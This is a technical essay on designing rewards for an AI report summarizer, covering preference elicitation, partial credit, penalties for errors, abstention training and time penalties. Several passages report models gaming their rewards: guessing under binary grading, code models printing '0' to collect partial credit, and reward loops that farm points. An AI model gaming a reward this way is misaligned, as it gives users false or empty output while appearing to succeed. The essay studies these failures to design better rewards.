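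The wording of questions matters too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with the AI responses they rewarded in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models. The priorities matched the broad pattern of qualities people rewarded, but on average they hardly matched the measurable text features meant to stand for those qualities. Requests about length were a better guide to how much weight people gave it. This suggests asking users "how long would you wait for the main findings?" rather than "how important is speed to you?".

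Asking the user a question is worthwhile if the possible answers would lead to different behaviour and the reward will be in use for a while. Half a minute of the user's time is a lot for a single 2-minute summary, but almost nothing if the reward will shape thousands of them.

### Reading the sentence alongside behaviour

Sometimes the user's actions already contain the missing information. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines instructions with demonstrations. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. A single demonstration fits many rewards. If a person guides a robot arm in a curve around a laptop, they may want to protect the laptop, keep the arm close to somebody on the other side, or have it move in curves. The instruction "Stay away" is ambiguous too, because it leaves out what to stay away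 from.

One method gives a language model an instruction, a demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. The language model looks for a clearer instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", that would explain why the demonstration departs from the shortest path. It then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to that instruction. As the reward model trains on the demonstrations, the method penalizes it whenever changing a number marked irrelevant changes the reward. The reward model can still use a number that was wrongly marked irrelevant, which made the method more robust than deleting all the numbers marked irrelevant.

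The researchers tested six simple preferences about a table, a laptop and a person. They shortened the instructions in two common ways, leaving out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The language model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, so nearly a quarter of the clarifications failed in a scene with only three objects. Clarification also improved the choice of relevant numbers. The F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms and is 1 at best, rose from 0.670 to 0.783, compared with 0.882 for instructions that were clear from the start. In separate tests with clear instructions, the method matched an earlier language-based one with up to 4.7 times less data.

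For the summarizer, a demonstration could be a summary the user once wrote by hand. If it covers the two hard parts and none of the easy ones, then "part of a summary" probably means the main findings, and the system's four easy parts may be worth very little to this user.

Corrections provide similar evidence. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, let people correct a simulated car by turning the steering wheel and speaking at the same time. A turn away from a traffic cone also changes the car's distance from puddles and its position in the lane, so the movement alone doesn't reveal what the person wanted. For each feature, a language model estimates whether the remark concerns it, how much its weight should change, and how certain that estimate is. The new weight is

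new weight = old weight + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ is how much the correction changed the feature, μ is the change the language model infers from the remark, and σ² is the uncertainty about μ. Λ controls how strongly the system keeps the weight near its old value, and it is smaller for features the remark concerns.

Suppose Λ is 1, ΔΦ is 0.4 and μ is 1. If the remark is perfectly clear, σ² is 0 and the weight rises by 1, as the remark suggests. If σ² is 1, it rises by 0.7. As the remark becomes vaguer and σ² grows, the change approaches 0.4, which is what the correction alone would produce.

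In simulation, corrections added little once the language model had interpreted the remark, partly because the simulated remarks closely matched the features. But in a study with 15 non-experts, some said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. The average error was 0.46 when the system learned from both remarks and corrections, 0.57 from remarks alone and 0.58 from corrections alone. Participants also ranked the combined system highest, though they didn't find it significantly easier to use than corrections alone.

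These methods are worth the effort when the evidence comes from work that people do anyway. Many users edit a summary before passing it on, and adding a short remark about an edit takes little effort. Producing demonstrations specially takes more. When Merker and colleagues compared answering their questions with physically guiding a robot, people rated the physical effort at 3.8 for answering and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload was also lower for answering, but that difference could have been due to chance.

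### Asking for the reason behind a choice

A user who picks the partial summary over the full one may do so because it arrived sooner or because it was shorter. With the summarizer's current running times, the shorter summary always arrives sooner, so no number of such choices can show which reason mattered. The difference matters if a faster version can write a full summary in 2 minutes, because a learned reward that favours short summaries would still score the partial one higher.

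Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created this problem on purpose in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. In their simulations, a robot should handle the larger of two cubes, but during training the larger cube always has the same colour within each task. A reward model can therefore get every comparison right using only colour. The researchers added a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger".

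The method represents the reason and each trajectory as lists of numbers, which can be pictured as arrows in space. It splits each trajectory's arrow into two parts, one along the reason's arrow and one at right angles to it. In the stricter of two versions, training makes the first part explain the choice and keeps the reward from the second nearly equal for both trajectories, so colour can have little effect on the result.

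The test swapped the colours. For picking up a cube, a reward model trained on choices alone ranked 60% of pairs correctly, and one also trained on reasons for those choices ranked 82% correctly. For placing a cube, the figures were 82% and 94%. With reasons for only a quarter of the choices, accuracy on the picking task was still 78%. But in a set-up with four tasks, adding reasons lowered accuracy at pulling a cube from 91% to 86%. A program supplied all the reasons, and they were always true, whereas people may give a wrong reason or a respectable one in place of the real one.

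In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also use what people leave out when they explain a choice. Their participants chose between mushrooms that differed in features such as colour, shape and smell, and described which features mattered. If a person mentions only colour and shape, the method treats the other features as irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps those features between the two mushrooms and records the same choice again. With three unmentioned features, one answer yields seven extra comparisons.

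In a study with 36 people, comparisons led to more accurate rewards when participants also described which features were important, especially when few features mattered. Adding these descriptions didn't take people significantly longer or frustrate them more. However, the researchers had told participants how to score the mushrooms they compared, so the study shows that people can communicate a known preference, which is easier than working out their own.

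For the summarizer, whose user never mentioned accuracy, this assumption causes harm if one summary in a pair contains an error that the user didn't notice. Swapping the error into the other summary while keeping the same choice teaches the reward model that errors don't matter. But a user can leave accuracy out of the explanation for a particular choice without having overlooked anything. If both summaries are accurate, accuracy played no part in the choice, so it is natural not to mention it. Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair, so in this case the swap changes nothing.

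In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analyses comparisons in which the important difference is hard to see. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split in people's choices means that the two options are about equally good. Xing's model multiplies the true difference in value by the attention people pay to it, so a large difference that nobody notices also produces an even split. Halving the attention quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better. Uneven attention can also make the fitted reward rank options wrongly. In one example with three options, most people choose correctly in every pair, but the fitted reward still places a worse option above a better one.

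Asking users for their reasons is most useful when qualities they can easily see, such as speed, length and format, always occur together in the data. It won't reveal an error that the user has missed, so the designer has to check the summaries against the report for accuracy or point out the error before asking for a choice.

### Comparative feedback

A remark such as "faster than that" gives the point of comparison missing from "I prefer it fast". If the user says it after a 10-minute run and is content after an 8-minute run, the longest acceptable run is at least 8 minutes but less than 10. The user judges only one output at a time and can name a single aspect of it. Someone choosing between two outputs may instead have to weigh a faster one against a more complete one.

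In *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a system to connect such remarks with changes in behaviour. They built 19,110 pairs of robot trajectories and described the differences within each pair with phrases such as "move faster". Neural networks turned the trajectories and the phrases into lists of numbers. Training aligned the numbers for each phrase with the difference between the numbers for the two trajectories it described. Given a new trajectory and a remark, the system looks for another trajectory that differs from the first in the way the remark describes.

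On new examples, the best version gave the matching descriptions an average score of 0.87, where guessing would score 0.5. In 100 test runs, the system started from the worst available trajectory and improved it step by step. But the users were simulated, and the system had only 22 trajectories to choose from. The researchers expected that improving one feature might sometimes make another worse. They suspect they didn't see this because the set was so small.

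The summarizer would soon run into that trade-off. A user who says "faster than that" hasn't specified what the system may sacrifice, so it could save time by skipping the hard parts, dropping the checks or writing less about everything. The user could usefully add "but keep the main findings". Each remark also gives only a direction, so the designer needs several rounds of feedback to find a limit. This takes little effort when the user can judge an output within seconds, but several rounds of 10-minute summaries would try most people's patience.

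### Staying uncertain about the intended reward

When nobody is available to answer, the system can consider several possible rewards rather than commit to one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer meant. The designer presumably chose the written reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, so any reward that would explain this choice remains possible. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later comes across lava. Taken literally, the written reward may not penalise lava. But a reward that heavily penalises lava would explain the designer's choice just as well, so a cautious robot goes around the lava.

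Similarly, suppose the designer of the summarizer tested the reward only on reports that were all summarized accurately. The designer can't tell from those tests whether the user doesn't mind errors or considers them disastrous. Dropping the accuracy checks would save the first kind of user 2 minutes but may mislead the second about the main findings. A designer who keeps both possibilities open and avoids the worse outcome will keep the checks.

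Uncertainty makes a system careful only if the designer adds a rule for caution. In the method of Merker and colleagues, the weight of a poorly taught feature could be positive or negative, with an average of zero, so a robot that acts on the average ignores that feature until the user's answers provide more information. One rule that adds caution is to score each summary under every candidate reward and train on the lowest score.

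Such a rule protects only against possibilities on the list of candidates. If none of the candidates involves accuracy, the system will drop the checks with complete confidence. A list that is too broad makes the system too cautious. If every small error counts as a catastrophe under one candidate, the safest output is always an empty page, which no user wants. Caution is worth this loss of usefulness when mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and when the user can later rule out the most extreme candidates.

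## Choosing numbers for full, partial, empty and wrong outputs

The ranking places a partial summary above an empty page and below a full summary, but training requires an exact value, p, for the partial summary. The designer can find p by asking the user to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. For now, the user should imagine that every output arrives at the same moment, so that time doesn't affect the choice.

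### The standard gamble

The method, known as the standard gamble, follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Health economists use it to put numbers on states of health. YHEC's short guide *Standard gamble* (2016) describes a version in which a person chooses between the certainty of living in a given state of health for some years and a risky option. The risky option leads either to full health for the same number of years or to immediate death. The interviewer varies the probability of death until the person finds both options equally good.

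In the summarizer example, the user chooses between a certain partial summary and a gamble that gives either a full summary or an empty page. The designer might first offer an 80% chance of a full summary, which the user accepts. At 20%, the user prefers the partial summary. The designer narrows the range until the user has no preference, at 40%. The gamble is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 on the scale, so the partial summary must also be worth 0.4. In general, the value p of a partial output equals the chance q of a full output at which the user is indifferent. The rest of the summarizer example uses p = 0.4.

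The user's answer to a question about a gamble has a definite meaning, and training relies on that meaning because it compares average rewards. If the designer instead asked the user to rate a partial summary from 0 to 1, it would be unclear what a rating of 0.4 meant.

The user's answer is accurate only if they understand the probabilities. Suppose a partial summary is worth 0.4 to the user, but a 30% chance feels to them like 40%. They will be indifferent at 30%, and the designer will write down p = 0.3. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* proposes a "tradeoff method" that avoids this error, but it requires a few more questions and more complicated gambles. A simpler precaution is to describe the gamble as numbers of reports: "Would you rather have ten partial summaries, or four full ones and six empty pages?" This also matches how the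 system will be used. Someone who refuses to gamble on a single important report may accept the same odds over a year of routine ones.

### What the number changes

The system attempts a full summary only when its chance of success exceeds p. Suppose it receives 100 reports, each with a 60% chance of success. With p = 0.4, it attempts all of them, and the user gets 60 full summaries and 40 empty pages. With p = 0.9, it attempts none, and the user gets 100 partial summaries. If a full summary is worth 1 and the user's true p is 0.4, the attempts are worth 60 and the partial summaries are worth 40, so setting p to 0.9 loses a third of the value.

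This dilemma exists only because a failed attempt returns nothing. The designer could have the system save the four easy parts first and return them if it hits the length limit. An attempt would then earn q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6q, which is more than 0.4 whenever there is any chance of success. The system should then always attempt the full summary, whether p was 0.1 or 0.9. If saving a draft is easy, it is a better use of the designer's time than asking more questions about p.

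A saved draft helps only if the system can detect that the attempt failed. It can recognize an empty page, but it may mistake a wrong summary for a correct one and submit it.

### The penalty for a wrong output

A wrong summary that the user believes is worse than no summary, so its value should be below zero. Call it −w, and let c be the system's confidence, meaning the probability that its full summary is right. Submitting the summary earns c × 1 − (1 − c) × w on average. An empty page earns 0, so the system should submit when c − w + cw > 0, which means

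c > w / (1 + w).

With w = 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. If the system could instead return a partial summary that is certain to be correct, submitting the full one has to earn more than 0.4. The condition becomes

c > (0.4 + w) / (1 + w),

which is 3.4/4, or 0.85. Having a safe alternative thus lowers the acceptable risk of error from 25% to 15%.

| Penalty w | Confidence needed against an empty page | Confidence needed against a sure partial summary |
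|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

In the top row, the designer has forgotten to penalize errors, so wrong and empty outputs both earn 0. An attempt then has a higher expected reward than an empty output, even with a 1% chance of being right.

The designer can also use the standard gamble to find w, by asking the user how likely a summary must be to be right before they would rather have it than nothing. If the answer is 75%, then w = 0.75/0.25 = 3, the value used from here on. To check this, the designer can ask how likely the summary must be to be right before the user would rather have it than a partial one. A user with p = 0.4 and w = 3 should say 85%. If they say 95%, at least one of the answers is off, because with p = 0.4 that would require w = 11.

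A success rate alone is not enough to decide between a full attempt and a partial summary, because failed attempts can be empty or wrong. If 80% of attempts are right, 15% are empty and 5% are wrong, the average reward is 0.8 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.65, well above the 0.4 for a partial summary. If 80% are right and the other 20% are all wrong, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the partial summary is the better choice.

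All these thresholds work only if the system's confidence is accurate. If it estimates a 90% chance of being right when the real chance is 70%, it will submit summaries that earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average.

### Why ordinary grading encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used the same calculation to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess might earn the point, so abstaining is never the best choice under this grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. To illustrate the problem, they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

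Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty comes from setting t = w/(1 + w) and solving for w, so a target of 0.75 corresponds to the summarizer's penalty of 3. (The September 2025 version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3.) Some school exams have used such penalties for years. Kalai and colleagues want the target stated openly because a single model can then be the best at every target. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others.

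They also acknowledge that dividing answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores how serious a mistake is. In a ten-part summary, one misspelled name and an invented main finding would both carry a 3-point penalty under a single value of w, so the designer has to decide which errors make a summary "wrong" or set separate penalties for them.

### Training models to abstain

Stating the penalty in a prompt has little effect by itself. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 then-leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The prompts allowed the models to abstain and warned of penalties of up to 100 points for a mistake. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. Several research groups have therefore built the penalty into the training reward.

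Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained a language model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained another model with a two-valued reward, which gave −1 for abstaining as well. They trained both models with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The two-valued reward gives an abstention and a wrong answer the same score, so training does not favor one over the other.

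The tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered factual questions with access to retrieved documents. The two-valued reward led to 60.3% correct and 39.5% wrong answers, with almost no abstentions. The three-valued reward led to 56.6% correct and 19.4% wrong answers, halving the errors while lowering accuracy by less than four points. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

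They then varied the reward for abstaining. With that reward in place of p and w = 1, the formula (p + w)/(1 + w) predicts how confident the model should be before it answers.

| Reward for abstaining | Predicted threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more often as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but the best reward depends on what an abstention is worth to the user. They score the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2.

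Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles and varied the penalty for mistakes from 0 to 20. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

They also trained a larger model on difficult mathematics problems. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on about 34% of the problems. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. For a user whose true w is 3, the model trained with a penalty of 1 would score about 69 points per 100 problems, while those trained with penalties of 0 and 10 would each score about 54. A penalty that is much too high can therefore be as bad for a user as no penalty.

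A fixed penalty also produces a model suited to only one level of risk. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model that adjusts to a penalty given in the prompt, but the model responded only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that training for stated confidence targets can give fine control over the confidence threshold while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

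### When an empty output scores best

A penalty can also make a system abstain on everything, as a penalty of 20 did in the puzzle experiment. Under the formula, a model with that penalty should answer only if it is at least 95% confident, so abstaining on hard puzzles makes sense, but the model abstained on the easy ones too. With a penalty of 10, the abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to 10%. The model with the higher penalty may have got stuck in that early phase.

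*KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen even with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, a model may rarely answer a difficult question correctly, so many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions score above average in these groups and become more common. Once a group contains only abstentions, they all score the same, and the model stops learning from that question even if it could have learned to answer it. Wei and colleagues used the same three rewards, but their model did not end up always abstaining. In their runs, abstentions became less common in groups that contained at least one correct answer, so the outcome probably depends on how often the model succeeds at the start.

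*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains this collapse mathematically, as a "dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The thresholds describe the best policy under a given penalty, but training may not reach that policy. The suggested fix resembles an earlier method in which the model states its confidence along with its answer. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

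With equal weights, a correct answer given with confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². A system that is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.64 on average if it states 80% confidence. If it claims certainty, it earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its average reward.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives a family of such rewards from the abstention thresholds. In the derivation, the system faces the same question at every target t between 0 and 1, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake, and answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. Stating its confidence honestly leads to the best choice at every target, so no other statement can earn more in total. The designer may give some targets more weight than others, and a weight of 2(1 − t)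 produces exactly the two Brier formulas above. For the summarizer, the designer could then apply the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85 after training, and change them later without retraining.

Earlier research had also found scores that favour empty outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, studied translation models, which score a translation by its probability given the original sentence. Translation programs normally look for a high-scoring translation using beam search, which examines only a few candidates at a time. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that always finds the highest-scoring one. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the highest-scoring German translation was empty.

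The cause is a bias towards short outputs. Each word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so longer translations tend to score lower. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to stopping immediately and 0.6 to each correct word. A ten-word translation has a probability of about 6 in 1,000, which is higher than that of the empty translation, but a twenty-word translation has a probability of about 4 in 100,000, which is lower. In the experiment, the empty translation was the most probable output for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

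Beam search had hidden the problem because it usually missed the empty translation. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations, while exact search scored 2.1. Dividing the model's score for each translation by the translation's length removed the bias, but exact search still did slightly worse than ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that this correction did not fix the underlying fault in the models. Better search or training only helps if the score ranks good outputs above empty ones.

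### Partial-credit curves

So far there has been only one kind of partial summary. If the system can cover any number of parts, the designer needs a value for each, and the values form a curve. Four simple curves for a ten-part report are:

| Parts covered | Linear | Squared | Threshold at seven parts | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0 |
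| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared curve is convex, so each additional part earns more than the one before. Suppose the system can cover only ten parts across two ten-part reports. Under the linear curve, covering half of each report earns 1, the same as completing one. Under the squared curve, each half earns 0.25, for a total of 0.5, while completing one report still earns 1. A user who would rather have something on both reports needs a curve that bends the other way, such as a square root, where each half earns 0.71.

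A convex curve also encourages gambling. Under the squared curve, an even chance of ten parts or none is worth 0.5, but a certain five parts are worth only 0.25. Both are worth 0.5 under the linear curve. The threshold curve gives a system with six parts a strong reason to add a seventh, even a poor one, because the reward jumps from 0 to 0.7. With all-or-nothing credit, the entire reward depends on the last part.

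The linear curve matches the user's answer of 0.4 for four parts, but it may be wrong for other amounts, so the designer can repeat the standard gamble for those. If the user values all eight easy parts together at only 0.5, the two hard parts with the main findings hold half the report's value, and a curve that counts parts would reward the easy ones too much. The threshold and all-or-nothing curves contradict the user's first sentence, since both give a four-part summary the same value as nothing.

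### Partial credit in code training

The most detailed evidence on partial credit comes from training models to write programs, where a set of tests checks each program automatically. *DeepCoder 14B Preview* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding model trained on about 24,000 problems. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test, and for problems with many tests the team used the 15 hardest, according to The Decoder's *Deepcoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. The team gave no partial credit because it might have taught the model to print memorized answers to known tests, or to handle simple special cases without solving the problem, according to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*.

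The model did well, but that alone doesn't show that the strict reward was responsible. *Agnostics* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the worry was justified. It gave a model 1 for a program that passed all its tests and 0.2 for any program that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The model often wrote a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed something like "0". This is the better strategy on a hard problem, where a real attempt with a 5% chance of success and a 30% chance of crashing earns 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average, while printing "0" earns 0.2.

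The argument for partial credit is that strict rewards often provide nothing to learn from. If none of the sampled programs passes every test, they all earn 0. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) therefore gives 0.2 for valid code, 0.4 if it runs without an error, 0.6 if it also prints anything, and up to 0.4 more for the share of tests passed. These stages target failures common in that project, such as crashes and missing output. But the program that prints "0" would earn at least 0.6 here, three times as much as in *Agnostics*.

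*RefineRL* (2026) proposes a squared reward as a compromise. It counts the tests a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total and squares the result. A program that first fails on the ninth of ten tests earns 0.64, and one that first fails on the fourth earns 0.09, so early successes contribute little.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared linear and all-or-nothing credit by changing only the reward. They trained three models with GRPO, and one of them also with a related method, RLOO. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

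| Model and method | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: linear | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the main set-up (the first row of the table), linear credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. Giving harder tests more weight did not help either.

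To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which none of the sampled programs was fully correct, since partial credit should help most there. One small training step hardly raised the likelihood of a known correct program. A language model then sorted the failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those that took a fundamentally wrong approach. Both kinds were present for 318 problems, and in 36.5% of these the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best repairable one. One program with a method that was far too slow passed 84% of its tests before running out of time. Rewarding the share of tests passed can therefore move the model away from a correct solution.

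These results come from fairly small models and training methods that compare samples within a group. The experiments also counted only complete solutions as successes, which is reasonable for code, because a program that passes 84% of its tests may be useless. But the summarizer's user has said that a partial summary has some value, so an experiment without credit for partial results can't show that p should be 0.

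### Partial credit as a training aid

Partial credit can express a preference or help a system learn. The summarizer's 0.4 expresses a preference, because the user values a partial summary. *Agnostics* gave 0.2 to programs that ran without errors but produced wrong answers. Nobody wanted such programs, but the researchers wanted to see whether the credit would help the model learn. A designer can tell the two purposes apart by asking whether the credit should remain if the system could already find the best policy.

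Training aids can change what the best policy is. Suppose the summarizer earns 0.1 each time it writes a part. If it can delete the part and write it again, it can collect points forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which indicates how much progress the system has made. Moving from s to a new situation s′ then earns the extra reward

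F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for the summarizer. If the potential is 0.1 for each part written, writing a part earns 0.1 and deleting it costs 0.1, so going round in a circle earns nothing. Adding such rewards never changes which policies are best, and no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* later worked out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

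This guarantee also prevents potential-based shaping from expressing the user's preference for a partial summary. The potential must return to its starting value of 0 when the run ends. A system that writes four parts and stops gains 0.4 along the way and loses 0.4 at the end, so shaping adds nothing to its total. If the original reward gives 1 for a full summary and 0 for everything else, a partial summary still gets the same total reward as an empty page. The designer must put the 0.4 in the original reward and base it on the summary the user receives. Rewarding parts as the system writes them would also reward attempts that later hit the length limit and return nothing.

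Shaping can help a method that learns from the reward at each step, because the system gets an early signal that it is making progress. It doesn't help methods that use only the total reward of each finished run, as the GRPO experiments above do, because the extra rewards cancel out before they can affect training. A designer who uses such a method can instead give partial credit early in training and remove it later. Li and colleagues tried this by rewarding the share of tests passed during the first 256 of 768 training steps and only complete solutions after that. The model solved 40.6% of problems with one attempt, the same as with all-or-nothing credit throughout.

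## Putting a price on speed

The 0.4 for a partial summary came from a gamble in which every output arrived at the same time. In practice, the full summary takes 10 minutes, the partial one takes 2, and the empty page takes no time. The user's second sentence, "I prefer it fast", is about these differences. A designer can turn it into a reward in several ways, and which output is best depends on the method chosen.

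### A price for every minute

The simplest way to reward speed is to subtract a fixed penalty, c, for each minute. (In the calculations about wrong summaries, c stood for confidence.) A full summary then earns 1 − 10c, a partial one 0.4 − 2c, and an empty page 0.

| Price per minute | Full | Partial | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
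| 0.25 | −1.50 | −0.10 | 0 |

The full summary earns 0.6 more for content than the partial one but takes 8 minutes longer, so it scores highest if c, the penalty per minute, is below 0.6/8 = 0.075. Between 0.075 and 0.2, the partial summary scores highest. Above 0.2, the penalty for the partial summary's 2 minutes exceeds the 0.4 it earns for content, so the system gets the most reward by returning an empty page immediately.

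A high penalty on running time can therefore make an empty page score better than part of a summary, even though the user prefers the partial summary. If that preference applies only when all else is equal, this scoring is consistent with it because the running times differ, unless the designer counts both as "fast". Hardly any user would want the empty page, so 0.2 is a sensible upper limit for the penalty either way.

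To find c, the designer can ask: "You could have a partial summary after 2 minutes. How long would you wait for the full one instead?" If the user says 12 minutes, the extra 10 minutes of waiting cancel out the extra 0.6 of content, so c = 0.06.

The price makes risky attempts less attractive. If an attempt at a full summary succeeds with probability q and otherwise returns an empty page after 10 minutes, it earns q − 0.6 on average. That exceeds the partial summary's 0.28 only if q is above 0.88, whereas 0.4 was enough when time was free. The price doesn't affect whether to submit a finished summary, because the 10 minutes have already passed whether the system submits it or an empty page. The system therefore still needs 75% confidence to submit.

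A fixed penalty per minute suits a user who says "every minute I wait costs me the same", such as someone who pays for computing time. It works much less well for a user who has a train to catch.

### Discounting

A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies the reward once for each minute that passes. The full summary gets γ¹⁰, the partial one 0.4γ², and the empty page 0. Since 0.4γ² is always above 0, the empty page never gets the highest reward, however strongly the designer penalizes delay. The full summary gets more than the partial one if γ⁸ is above 0.4, so γ must be above about 0.892. At γ = 0.9, their rewards are close, at 0.35 and 0.32.

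Discounting encourages delay when rewards are negative. A wrong summary loses 3 points. At γ = 0.9, that penalty shrinks to 2.43 if the summary arrives after 2 minutes and to 1.05 after 10, so a late error is penalized less than an early one. Suppose the system has finished a summary by minute 2 but is only 60% sure of it. The expected reward for submitting it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 before discounting. A system that has to return something would gain by waiting another 8 minutes, and one that may return an empty page will do that instead.

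Whether this is a fault depends on what the discount stands for. If the user says "I may have left by then", γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance each minute that they give up waiting. A late error is then less harmful because the user is less likely to read it. But if the user means "it's less use to me later", a late error does as much harm as an early one, and the designer should discount only the positive rewards. A full summary after 10 minutes then earns 0.35 if right and −3 if wrong, so the system needs to be 90% sure before submitting it.

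### Deadlines, conditions and budgets

Other remarks about speed call for other rules. The table gives the reward under each of them.

| Rule | Full | Partial | Empty | What the user might say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing counts after 5 minutes | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | "My meeting starts in five minutes" |
| Bonus of up to 0.2 for speed, only for correct summaries of at least four parts | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0 | "Get it right, then be quick" |
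| Price of 0.001 per minute | 0.99 | 0.398 | 0 | "If the result is the same, I'd rather have it sooner" |
| Average of 6 minutes, enforced by a price near 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | "I can spare an hour for ten reports" |

A deadline gives the system no reason to finish early, since a summary after 1 minute earns as much as one after 5. It can also encourage risky attempts when running times vary. Suppose the deadline is 11 minutes and a full summary has a 30% chance of running over. Attempting the full summary earns 0.7 on average, while a partial summary earns 0.4, so the system would attempt the full one and leave the user with nothing for three meetings out of ten. Saving a partial summary first prevents this.

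The speed bonus in the second row falls from 0.2 for an instant output to 0 for one that takes 10 minutes. Without a condition, this would be the same as subtracting 0.02 per minute, since every output would start with 0.2. With the condition, an empty page gets no bonus, so it can't beat a partial summary however large the bonus is. A bonus above 0.75 would still make the partial summary beat the full one. If the designer wants speed to matter only between full summaries, the condition must require all ten parts.

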